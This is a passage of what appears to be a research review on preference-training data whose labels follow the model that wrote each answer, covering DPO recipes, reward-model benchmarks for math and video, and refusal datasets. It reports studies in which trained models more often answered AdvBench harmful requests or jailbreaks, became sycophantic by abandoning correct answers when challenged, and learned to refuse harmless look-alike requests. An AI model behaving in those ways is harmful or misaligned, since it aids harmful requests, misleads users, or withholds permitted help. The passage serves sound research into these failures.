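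With the general prompts, the recipe hardly affected the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Each student's seven averages lay within two percentage points of one another. Some scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47 percent on the knowledge test MMLU after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but 37 percent after training to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 39 percent with the first recipe and 50 percent with the second.

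The safety prompts produced much larger differences. The researchers gave each trained student 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who decides | Attack success, average of six students (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer in SafeRLHF | Student's | Authorship | 57 | 31–69 |
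| Larger open model's | Student's | Authorship | 55 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | Authorship | 54 | 30–66 |
| Best of six small models | Worst of the six | Reward model | 28 | 3–45 |
| Preferred answer in SafeRLHF | Other answer in SafeRLHF | People | 26 | 4–41 |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of the eleven | Reward model | 22 | 4–39 |
| Student's best | Student's worst | Reward model | 14 | 1–29 |

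For every student, self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate, and the three recipes that paired an outside answer directly with the student's own gave the three highest. The researchers reached the same conclusion using prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF.

With 100 requests, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The gap between direct pairing and self-generated pairs is far larger than that, but some other gaps are not. For Qwen2-7B, for example, the eleven-model pool gave 30 percent and self-generated pairs gave 27 percent.

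The ranking of the better recipes also depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the eleven-model pool had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, with all six students. It averaged 36 percent, compared with 54 percent for self-generated pairs. Students trained on their own answers apparently often avoided harm without using the usual refusal phrases. Direct pairing still did worst, with averages between 77 and 86 percent.

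### Shortcut, distance or wrong labels

When student models were trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. When the student generated both answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones gave GPT-4o's answers and the student's scores that barely overlapped. The scores overlapped much more when both answers came from the student.

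Across all students and recipes, attack success was lowest when the preferred and rejected answers were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues suggest that very separable pairs let the student rely on superficial cues, while barely separable pairs contain too little information about safety. The result is consistent with students learning a shortcut but does not show that they did, because clear refusals paired with harmful answers would also be easy to separate, and there the easy cue would be the concept the student is meant to learn.

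The researchers tried removing three suspected cues from the pairs that matched SafeRLHF's preferred answers with the student's. Attack success was 51 percent before any change, 49 percent after they matched the average lengths, 60 percent after they deleted formatting marks, and 53 percent after they kept only pairs with equal ratings for relevance. These results do not rule out a source shortcut, because Sun and colleagues found that word choice alone usually identifies a model.

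Direct pairing may instead have failed because students learn poorly from answers they would rarely produce. Moving from self-generated pairs to direct pairing both widens the gap between the two answers and adds text the student didn't write. The original SafeRLHF pairs help separate these causes. They have the same chosen answers as the recipe in the table's first row, but other models wrote their rejected answers. Replacing those rejected answers with the student's own brings the data closer to the student, yet attack success rose for every student, from an average of 26 percent to 57 percent. The data's distance from the student therefore can't alone explain why direct pairing failed.

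However, wrong labels could explain it. People had compared the two answers in each original pair, but nobody checked that the preferred SafeRLHF answer was safer than the student's. All six students had already received some safety training, so some of their own answers were presumably refusals. Training a student to prefer a more compliant answer over a refusal teaches it to comply. The study does not report how often this happened. It describes a variant in which a reward model chooses the preferred answer from GPT-4o's and the student's. Results for this variant would help distinguish wrong labels from source cues, but the results tables omit them.

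Distance may still play a smaller part. The same kind of judge ranked the eleven-model pool and the self-generated answers, and the self-generated ones led to lower attack success, 14 percent against 22 on average. But this comparison does not fully isolate distance, because some models in the pool probably won more often than others, so an answer's source still partly predicts whether it was preferred.

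### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide the strongest evidence for labeling answers by which model wrote them. They propose that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when both are worse than what it could write itself.

Their simplest experiment used bold headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters put an average of 5.9 headings in each answer. After fine-tuning to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a three-heading answer beat a two-heading one, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. DPO had taught the model to exaggerate the difference between the two answers rather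 than match the better one, and it would do the same with a difference that came only from the answers' sources.

The main experiment started from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. Tülu 3's preference pairs come from a pool of mostly strong models, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and the 8-billion-parameter model it trains, but had Qwen2.5-3B write every chosen answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B write every rejected one. This produced about 265,000 pairs.

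| Model or training data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B itself | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B itself | 45.8 |
| Student after Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Student after Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Student after Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Student after Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

The student scored well above both models that wrote its training data. To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the Qwen pairs, and it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5 percent of the time. Training with GPT-4o's choices as labels gave an average of 62.9. The scores barely changed, even though an answer's source no longer always predicted its label. Labeling answers by which model wrote them therefore seems to have done little harm on these benchmarks.

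### Why a difference between weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the effect for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector *θ* that assigns an input *x* to class 1 if the inner product of *θ* and *x* is at least zero. The perfect classifier is *θ**, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and *θ**. A better teacher *c* supplies the chosen label for each input and a worse teacher *r* the rejected one. The loss is

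−[log *p*(*y*_c|*x*) − log *p*(*y*_r|*x*)],

and its downhill direction is (*y*_c − *y*_r)*x*. Inputs on which the teachers agree therefore have no effect. With normally distributed inputs and teacher vectors of length one, the average step is proportional to *θ*_c − *θ*_r.

Write *α*_c, *α*_r and *α*_0 for the cosines of the angles that the teachers and the student make with *θ**. The step moves the student toward *θ** by an amount proportional to *α*_c − *α*_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one. The step also carries the teachers' errors. Let *e*_c, *e*_r and *e*_0 be the parts of the three length-one vectors that are perpendicular to *θ**. Training at first improves the student if

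(*α*_c − *α*_r)(1 − *α*_0²) > *α*_0 ⟨*e*_0, *e*_c − *e*_r⟩.

The right side is large only if the teachers' errors point in nearly the same direction as the student's. Errors in random directions are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the condition usually holds. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of random teacher pairs satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

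The guaranteed gain can be tiny, and it depends on stopping training in time. With perpendicular errors, the best stopping point in this example raises the student's accuracy from 80 to about 80.2 percent. With unlimited training, the student would end up pointing along *θ*_c − *θ*_r. The cosine between that direction and *θ** is 0.279/1.279, or 0.22, which gives an accuracy of 57 percent, below that of either teacher. The theorem explains how weak teachers can help a stronger student, but it doesn't explain why the language model gained six points.

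Source artifacts can violate the assumption that errors are random, because a model's habits recur across its answers and models with similar training share many of them. Curci and colleagues object on these grounds that the noise in a fixed pair is systematic and does not average out.

### What differs between the two sides

Geng and colleagues' pairs contain visible traces of which model wrote each answer. Chosen answers from Qwen 3B averaged 709 tokens, and rejected ones from Qwen 1.5B averaged 777. The gap was wider for Llama 3B and 1B, at 779 and 1,041 tokens, and wider still for Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B, at 777 and 1,318. In Tülu 3's judged pairs, the averages were almost equal, at 444 and 441. The Qwen 3B answers also had a richer vocabulary, with 6.6 million distinct two-token sequences compared with 5.1 million for Qwen 1.5B.

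The researchers suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. If so, a student could do well on these pairs by learning to avoid repetition. Repetition would hint at which model wrote an answer, but avoiding it would also be a real improvement. Reading through the Qwen pairs, the researchers found other useful differences, such as a correct solution paired with a wrong one, or worked steps paired with a bare answer.

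Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student model's scores after training rose with the gap between the paired models' average ratings, up to a gap of about 0.55 points, and then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than it was before training. In these two cases, both answers were far better than the student's own, and training made the student less likely to produce either one. The researchers suggest that the student was unlearning good behavior in the rejected answers.

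Size does not always identify the better model, even within a family. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), a study of merging what students learn from several such pairs, used search agents from the ZeroSearch family. Preferring the 7-billion-parameter agent to the 3-billion one lowered a Qwen3-8B student's F1 score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Elsewhere in the study, size-based labels matched the correct answers in 84.5 to 89.1 percent of agent tasks but only about 66 percent of reasoning tasks. These figures cover fewer than a quarter of the pairs, because in most of the others both answers were wrong.

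The chosen model in a pair can also be better on one trait and worse on another. Qwen 3B beats Qwen 1.5B on most benchmarks but is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). It averaged 57.6 percent on three tests of jailbreak resistance, while the smaller model averaged 71.1. After training on this pair, the student's score fell from 90.1 percent to 74.7. It fell only to 89.2 with Qwen 1.5B chosen over Qwen 0.5B, where the chosen model is more resistant. The direction of the gap doesn't fully explain these drops, because Llama 3B is also more resistant than Llama 1B, yet training on that pair lowered the student's score to 82.0. Training on Tülu 3's judged pairs lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts may have contributed.

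### How Olmo 3 used the recipe

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models. Its developers adopted delta learning because further training to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers made their reasoning model worse (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They instead paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones and trained with DPO, which improved scores on a wide range of benchmarks.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those of 23 models. The data also includes 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

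Blank and colleagues found that preference training made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?". The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer in 12 percent of cases before preference training and 32 percent after it. Qwen3-32B switches 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

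Training on the fixed Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35 percent. Reversing the labels on the same texts gave a rate of 0.6 percent, so the direction of the pairing caused the change. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. In 15 more training runs with other pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the student's rate. The likelihood-ratio result for DPO predicts such a pattern.

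The pairs contain almost no examples of the habit. A language-model judge found that 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones agreed with the user's view. The student apparently picked up a difference between the two source models from texts that do not show it. A developer who compared the two models only on the benchmarks they hoped to improve would have missed that difference.

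### Fixed pairs against judged pools

Curci and colleagues tested whether fixed pairs work as well as pairs drawn from a judged pool of answers when the prompts stay the same. They started with the preference data of OLMo 2, the previous generation of Olmo models, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They then replaced every chosen answer with one from Qwen3-4B and every rejected answer with one from Qwen3-0.6B, and trained six student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The original data raised the average score of all six students. The fixed pairs lowered the scores of three, and the other three either stayed the same or improved much less than they had with the original data.

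Four other fixed pairs, from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, did slightly better on average but still fell far short. When the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that the prompts were designed for, the original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

Several measurements suggest that students were learning to recognize which model wrote an answer. Accuracy at ranking the training pairs was about 27 percent higher with fixed pairs than with the original data, although benchmark scores were lower. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82 percent of its pairs. In the OLMo 2 pairs, length did little to distinguish chosen from rejected answers, but a classifier using only 11 style features, such as bold text and heading marks, separated them on math problems with an AUC of 0.83. For another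 pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, the AUC was 1.

They did not remove the style cues and retrain, so the evidence linking them to the poor benchmark scores is indirect. They did test their formula's prediction that more generators should weaken any one habit. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the answer from the higher tier, without using a judge. Compared with the average fixed pair, this raised the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one student, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.06 for the fourth. All these gains were well below those from the judged data, so variety among the generators accounts for only part of the difference.

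Gains of about a point are also hard to interpret. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used one model to write both answers to 3,500 math problems and varied which of the two was correct. The student model started at about 71.1 percent and reached between 71.9 and 73.0 percent with every combination, including when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Preference training can evidently raise a score slightly even when the labels are reversed and both answers come from the same model.

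### Which model should write the rejected answers

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) held the chosen answers fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers first trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems, then trained them with DPO on another 24,000. GPT-4o wrote every chosen solution. The researchers ran the code to confirm that every chosen solution worked and every rejected one failed at least one test, so wrong labels can't explain the results.

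The table gives the share of sampled solutions that worked on 5,000 new problems. The first column of results is a control in which the student imitated the chosen solutions and saw no rejected ones.

| Student | More imitation, no rejected answers (%) | Rejected answers from the original student (%) | Rejected answers from the student after imitation (%) | Rejected answers from smaller models (%) |
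|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 combinations, training worked better with a smaller model's rejected answers than with the student's own. The three smaller students did worse when trained against their own mistakes than when trained to imitate more solutions. Smaller Llama models worked about as well as smaller Qwen models, and results on math problems were similar. The advantage is less clear when each student gives only its most likely solution. In that test, the 72-billion-parameter student solved between 68.1 and 68.6 percent of problems after training with smaller models' rejected answers, and 68.3 or 68.0 percent after training with its own.

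To find out what made the smaller models' answers useful, the researchers altered them. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.92 percent with random gibberish of the same length, almost exactly its score from imitation alone. It scored 61.97 percent with wrong solutions to other problems, 61.65 with the same solutions with their code tokens shuffled, and 62.63 with wrong solutions to the right problem. Gibberish is extremely easy to tell from working code, and training lowered its probability the most. A perfect cue to each answer's source therefore taught this student almost nothing, but it did not hurt its score.

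Cai and colleagues attribute the trouble with the student's own mistakes to near misses. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one on exactly the point that matters. A program that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, is a near miss because it fails only when all the numbers are negative. Lowering its probability can also lower that of the correct program, because the two share most of their code.

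Another experiment supports this account. The researchers sampled eight wrong solutions per problem from each source and selected those to which the student, after its imitation stage, assigned either high or low probability. They matched the two selections on length and on the share of tests passed. The low-probability solutions worked better as rejected answers for all five sources. With solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the student scored 63.14 percent when it trained against the low-probability ones and 61.88 percent when it trained against the high-probability ones.

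### Why the results differ

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* and *More is Less* tested different uses of the student's answers, so they do not necessarily conflict, even though the best data in the first study came from outside the student. Cai and colleagues used the student's answers only as rejected answers, paired with a stronger model's chosen ones, and Wang and colleagues also found that arrangement to be the worst. Cai and colleagues' comparisons did not include the recipe that worked best for safety, in which the student writes both answers.

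In several of the failures, the rejected answers contained behavior worth keeping. The student's near misses contained mostly correct code, and answers from a 32-billion-parameter model were better than anything the 8-billion-parameter student could write. In the safety experiment, the student's rejected answers probably included refusals. This reading is an inference across studies, but it would explain why closeness to the student helps when a judge picks the better of two answers the student might give, and hurts when the recipe treats all of the student's answers as rejected.

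How the two models' answers differ depends on the type of task. For code and math, a larger model is usually more accurate, and tests can catch the exceptions. Safety and resistance to pressure do not reliably improve with size, so two models chosen for their difference in ability may not differ on these traits, or the more capable model may be worse.

Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues got conflicting results with fixed pairs, and task type can't explain the conflict because they used several of the same benchmarks. Geng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from Qwen2.5-3B over Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its average rose by 5.0 points, compared with 4.8 for OLMo 2's own judged data. Curci and colleagues' fixed pairs did not improve the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The studies differed in student size, generators, benchmark mix and length cue. Curci and colleagues'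 chosen answers from Qwen3-4B were mostly longer than the rejected ones, while Geng and colleagues' chosen answers from Qwen2.5-3B were shorter on average. Length can't be the full explanation, because Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length cue and also did poorly. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

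## Reward-model benchmarks whose labels follow the generator

Developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. A reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the better answer higher.

If the better answers in a benchmark mostly come from one source, a reward model can score well just by identifying the source, and developers may pick a less useful model as a result. Suppose the stronger of two generators wrote the better answer in 80 percent of the pairs. A reward model that always prefers the stronger generator's answer scores 80 percent. Another that evaluates content scores 75 percent, and is equally accurate whoever wrote the answers. Developers who choose the higher score get the first model, which does no better than chance when both answers come from the same generator.

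### Human solutions against GPT-4's mistakes

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. In each of its mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong one. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while GPT-4's were much longer. According to *AceMath* (2024), a report on mathematics models, accuracy on these pairs had risen above 95 percent.

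Kim, Kang and colleagues introduced a replacement called RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). They had GPT-4 rewrite the human solutions and collected nine wrong solutions to each problem from various models. A reward model had to score the correct solution above all nine. Most did so on about 30 percent of problems or fewer.

The drop has more than one cause. One is that guessing succeeds half the time with two candidates but only a tenth of the time with ten. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) separated the causes by scoring 14 reward models on 16 versions of the test. The table shows four of the models on four versions.

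| Reward model | Human solution vs. GPT-4's wrong one (%) | Rewritten solution vs. one wrong answer from a random model (%) | Rewritten solution vs. nine such answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Oasst, 1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 7.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 68.9 | 20.1 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.9 | 59.4 |

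Rewriting the correct solutions lowered Oasst's score from 95 percent to far below chance. When the wrong answers came from random models, Oasst did no better than guessing. Its original score therefore came almost entirely from differences between human and GPT-4 text, and the researchers suspect a length bias.

Rewriting did not change Skywork-Reward's score, which fell only when the wrong answers came from other models. Either the style of GPT-4's wrong solutions or the kind of mistake in them had made them easy to reject. InternLM2's score fell most when the number of wrong answers increased from one to nine. The original pairs had also obscured how good Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was. It did much better once neither the correct nor the wrong answers came from a single unusual source.

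Kim and colleagues then checked which versions of the benchmark predict a reward model's usefulness. They had each reward model pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions from one language model, and measured how far its scores drifted from true accuracy as the number of candidates grew. When MetaMATH-Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, benchmark scores on the original pairs explained 3 percent of the variation in this drift. Rewriting the correct solutions raised this to 18 percent. Taking the wrong answer from a random model as well raised it to 82 percent, and using nine wrong answers instead of one raised it to 94 percent. Most of the improvement came from removing the difference in sources.

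### What later benchmarks changed

In the code and mathematics parts of *RM-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. Their lengths are nearly equal, with averages of 319 and 321 tokens for the concise mathematics answers. Each answer also comes in longer and more heavily formatted versions, so the benchmark can pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate incorrect one.

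However, using a single generator can make a benchmark less predictive of drift. Kim and colleagues rebuilt this design with one correct and one wrong GPT-4o answer, each written in three styles, and its scores explained 41 percent of the variation in drift. When they instead used three correct and three wrong answers from a pool of models, the scores explained 89 percent. In use, a reward model scores many kinds of text, and restyling one answer covers few of them.

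Drawing answers from a pool of models reduces the asymmetry but may not remove it. In the same researchers' safety test, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 11.6 percent of the chosen answers and 1.3 percent of the rejected ones. Dolphin, a model known for complying with harmful requests, wrote 11.3 percent of the chosen answers and 23.5 percent of the rejected ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) draws answers from 20 models and, for most prompts, sets one good answer against three bad ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. For factual questions, the researchers compared sets of four answers from one model with sets that mixed models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Mixing sources seems harmless here, probably because the same models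 could supply both accurate and inaccurate answers.

How the researchers obtained the wrong answers mattered more. Some came from models instructed to insert subtle errors, and reward models caught these more easily than natural mistakes. The final set still mixes 213 natural cases with 269 instructed ones, because the natural mistakes were too few on their own. For prompts with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", Malik and colleagues took all four answers from one model. Otherwise the benchmark might have compared a poor answer that met the constraint with an excellent one that missed it.

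Other benchmarks address different weaknesses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues) alters a reward model's inputs in ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses human preferences and checkable tasks to predict how good a language model will be after training with a given reward model.

### A lean toward the base model's own answers

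Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. To find out whether the base model affects the reward model's judgments, Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank them. Because the reward models ranked the same answers, differences in answer quality could not explain differences between their rankings.

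Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers compared reward models trained on the same data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers written by Tulu, also ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another dataset did.

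The experiment does not show whether a reward model responds to its family's style or shares that family's knowledge and mistakes. In either case, a benchmark whose correct answers came mostly from Llama models would give reward models built on Llama an advantage.

### Predicting human votes without seeing the videos

Labels can follow the generator even when people judge every pair. In benchmarks of AI-generated video, people choose the better of two clips, and some generators win far more often than others. In VideoGen-RewardBench, win rates range from 16.8 percent for EasyAnimate v4 to 80.9 percent for Kling 1.5.

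In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the human labeling is explained by which generators made the clips. Their blind baseline used only the identities of the two generators in each pair, not the videos. It learned which generator usually beats which from four fifths of the pairs, then predicted the labels for the remaining fifth.

| Benchmark | Generators | Generator names only (%) | VideoReward (%) | Best of nine reward models (%) |
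|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

In all three cases, predicting the labels from the generators' names alone was more accurate than using VideoReward, the reward model with the best average on the researchers' own benchmark. Two versions of UnifiedReward did better than the names on GenAI-Bench, scoring above 80 percent, so they must have used something besides the generator's identity.

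The baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't show that reward models use it. The baseline also had an advantage, because a reward model has to recognize the generator from the clip. There is some evidence that VideoReward relies on generators' past performance. It picked Sora, which was absent from its training data, in 47.9 percent of Sora's VBench-2.0 comparisons, while people preferred Sora in 61.9 percent. It picked CogVideo in 40.9 percent, close to CogVideo's 44.8 percent in the older benchmark but well above the 28.1 percent in which people preferred it on VBench-2.0. VideoReward overrated both generators it had trained on and underrated both new ones, although with only four generators this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

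### Changing one property of a video

Li and colleagues built their own benchmark by pairing generated clips with altered versions that were worse in a known way, so they didn't need people to label each pair. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of alteration. To confirm that people notice the changes, they had raters judge 45 pairs of each kind.

| Alteration | Best of nine reward models (%) | People (%) |
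|---|---|---|
| Cut the clip into six segments and reorder them | 60.8 | 100 |
| Hold some frames so that the motion stutters | 71.6 | 93 |
| Regenerate the motion between fixed frames | 84.7 | 100 |
| Edit or remove one detail of the prompt | 78.9 | 98 |
| Use 8 generation steps instead of 50 | 80.5 | 84 |
| Have a weaker generator continue from the first frame | 76.3 | 98 |
| Use a 5-billion-parameter generator | 89.6 | 98 |
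| Use a 1.3-billion-parameter generator | 81.6 | 100 |

The first two alterations use only frames from the original clip, so a reward model can't succeed by judging single images or recognizing a different generator. VideoReward was the best reward model on both, but it preferred the correctly ordered clip only 60.8 percent of the time. Six of the nine models scored at or below chance on this test. Counting ties as errors lowered some scores, but VideoReward still led with 61.0 percent when the researchers excluded ties. Showing it more frames raised its accuracy to 66.1 percent, the highest of any model.

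Scores on the older benchmarks did not predict this weakness. GenAI-Bench ranked the nine reward models in the same order as the test with the 5-billion-parameter generator, but its correlation with the frame-order test was −0.15. PickScore, which scores each frame separately, had the best average on the three tests that substitute a weaker generator but scored 45.0 percent on reordered clips.

### Training on altered videos

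Li and colleagues also made 160,000 altered pairs and trained two reward models on them. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the same base model as VideoReward and was trained on these pairs alone. IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward itself, which had already been trained on a larger set of human preferences.

| Benchmark | VideoReward: human labels (%) | IsoVRM-Q2: altered pairs (%) | IsoVRM-VR: both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
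| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0, all pairs | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

Without any human labels, IsoVRM-Q2 came within about two points of VideoReward on the two benchmarks with the most similar human comparisons. Most of this performance did not depend on learning to tell generators apart. When the researchers removed the three generator substitutions from training, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the benchmarks other than VBench-2.0.

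The gain on VBench-2.0 is harder to interpret. Kling won 81.2 percent of its comparisons when IsoVRM-VR judged them and 64.6 percent when people did, while CogVideo won 9.7 percent with IsoVRM-VR and 28.1 percent with people. IsoVRM-VR therefore exaggerated the differences people saw between the generators. The benchmark rewards this, because picking winners by the generators' names alone scores 78.2 percent.

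Altered pairs can also introduce a new source artifact, because the original clip is always labeled better than the processed one. On new prompts with the same eight alterations, both trained models scored at least 99 percent on six of the alterations. One of the six was the reduction in generation steps, where people agreed with the label only 84 percent of the time. The models may have learned to detect traces of processing that viewers barely notice, although their results on human-labeled benchmarks show that they learned more than that.

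The researchers then used each reward model to train a video generator. Raters preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2 percent of 240 comparisons, and preferred the one trained with IsoVRM-VR to the VideoReward one in 57.1 percent. The comparisons covered only 80 prompts, each judged three times, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

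### When the generator is fair evidence

A reward model that recognizes each generator's typical quality is useful for ranking generators, because better generators do make better outputs. Someone choosing among ten video generators, for example, wants to know which one usually wins. The model is less reliable for new generators, as VideoReward's treatment of Sora suggests, and for prompts on which the usual loser does better.

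The argument fails when one generator makes both outputs, as in reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' training runs, the generator made eight videos for each prompt, and training favored those that scored above the rest of the group. The same generator made all eight, so its identity can't help a reward model choose among them.

Kim and colleagues had each of the 14 reward models choose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, all written by the same language model. Oasst came last, although it had scored 95.1 percent on the original RewardBench pairs. It chose a correct solution for 26.2 percent of problems when one language model wrote the solutions and 26.6 percent when another did. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had scored only 66.4 percent on those pairs, but it chose correctly for 52.8 percent of problems with both language models.

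A reward model that chooses well among a language model's current answers can still improve that model little in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested reward models on a Tulu model with an average benchmark score of 54.1. Three reward models built on Llama were better at choosing among 16 of its answers than nine good ones built on Tulu. But reinforcement learning with the Llama-based reward models raised the Tulu model's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4, compared with 59.5 to 60.7 for the Tulu-based ones. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

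## Refusal data and the habits it teaches

The prompts a model should refuse usually come from collections of harmful requests, and the prompts it should answer come from general instruction sets. In *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests with refusals from a safety dataset and 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers from Alpaca, a general instruction set. A model can fit such a mixture by refusing anything that resembles the safety dataset, including harmless requests that share its topics or phrasing.

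Guard models that judge answers need a different mixture, with both harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts. Safety-trained models mostly refuse such prompts, so builders often use them for the harmless answers and use models without safety training for the harmful ones. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to balance the two kinds of answer when they built WildGuardMix, one of the most widely used guard datasets. They sent each generated prompt to eight models, including three Dolphin models, with an added instruction to refuse or comply, and GPT-4 checked the results. Harmful and harmless prompts each received both refusals and compliant answers, and any of the eight models could write either kind.

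Other builders take all their answers from one model. In BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B wrote the answers and people labeled them, so an answer's label can't be guessed from its source. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) started the same way in *Aegis2.0*, with answers from an early Mistral model that had little safety training. It complied so often that the data contained too few refusals, so they added 5,200 refusals from Gemma-2-27B, which made up 30 percent of the dataset's 17,368 prompt-answer pairs. This fixed the shortage but added a second source that supplied only safe answers.

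Balancing the labels within each dataset does not remove this kind of cue. *GSPR* (2025) trains its guard on 3,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe examples from each dataset that has enough of both. Knowing the dataset then no longer helps predict the label, but knowing which model wrote an answer still can.

### Why a refusal opening works as a source classifier

Suppose every answer in the safety dataset opens with the same refusal phrase and no answer in the instruction set does. The training loss at the first token is then the loss of a classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from. This loss is lowest when the odds of refusing a prompt equal the likelihood ratio derived earlier, here of the safety dataset to the instruction set, multiplied by the ratio of their sizes.

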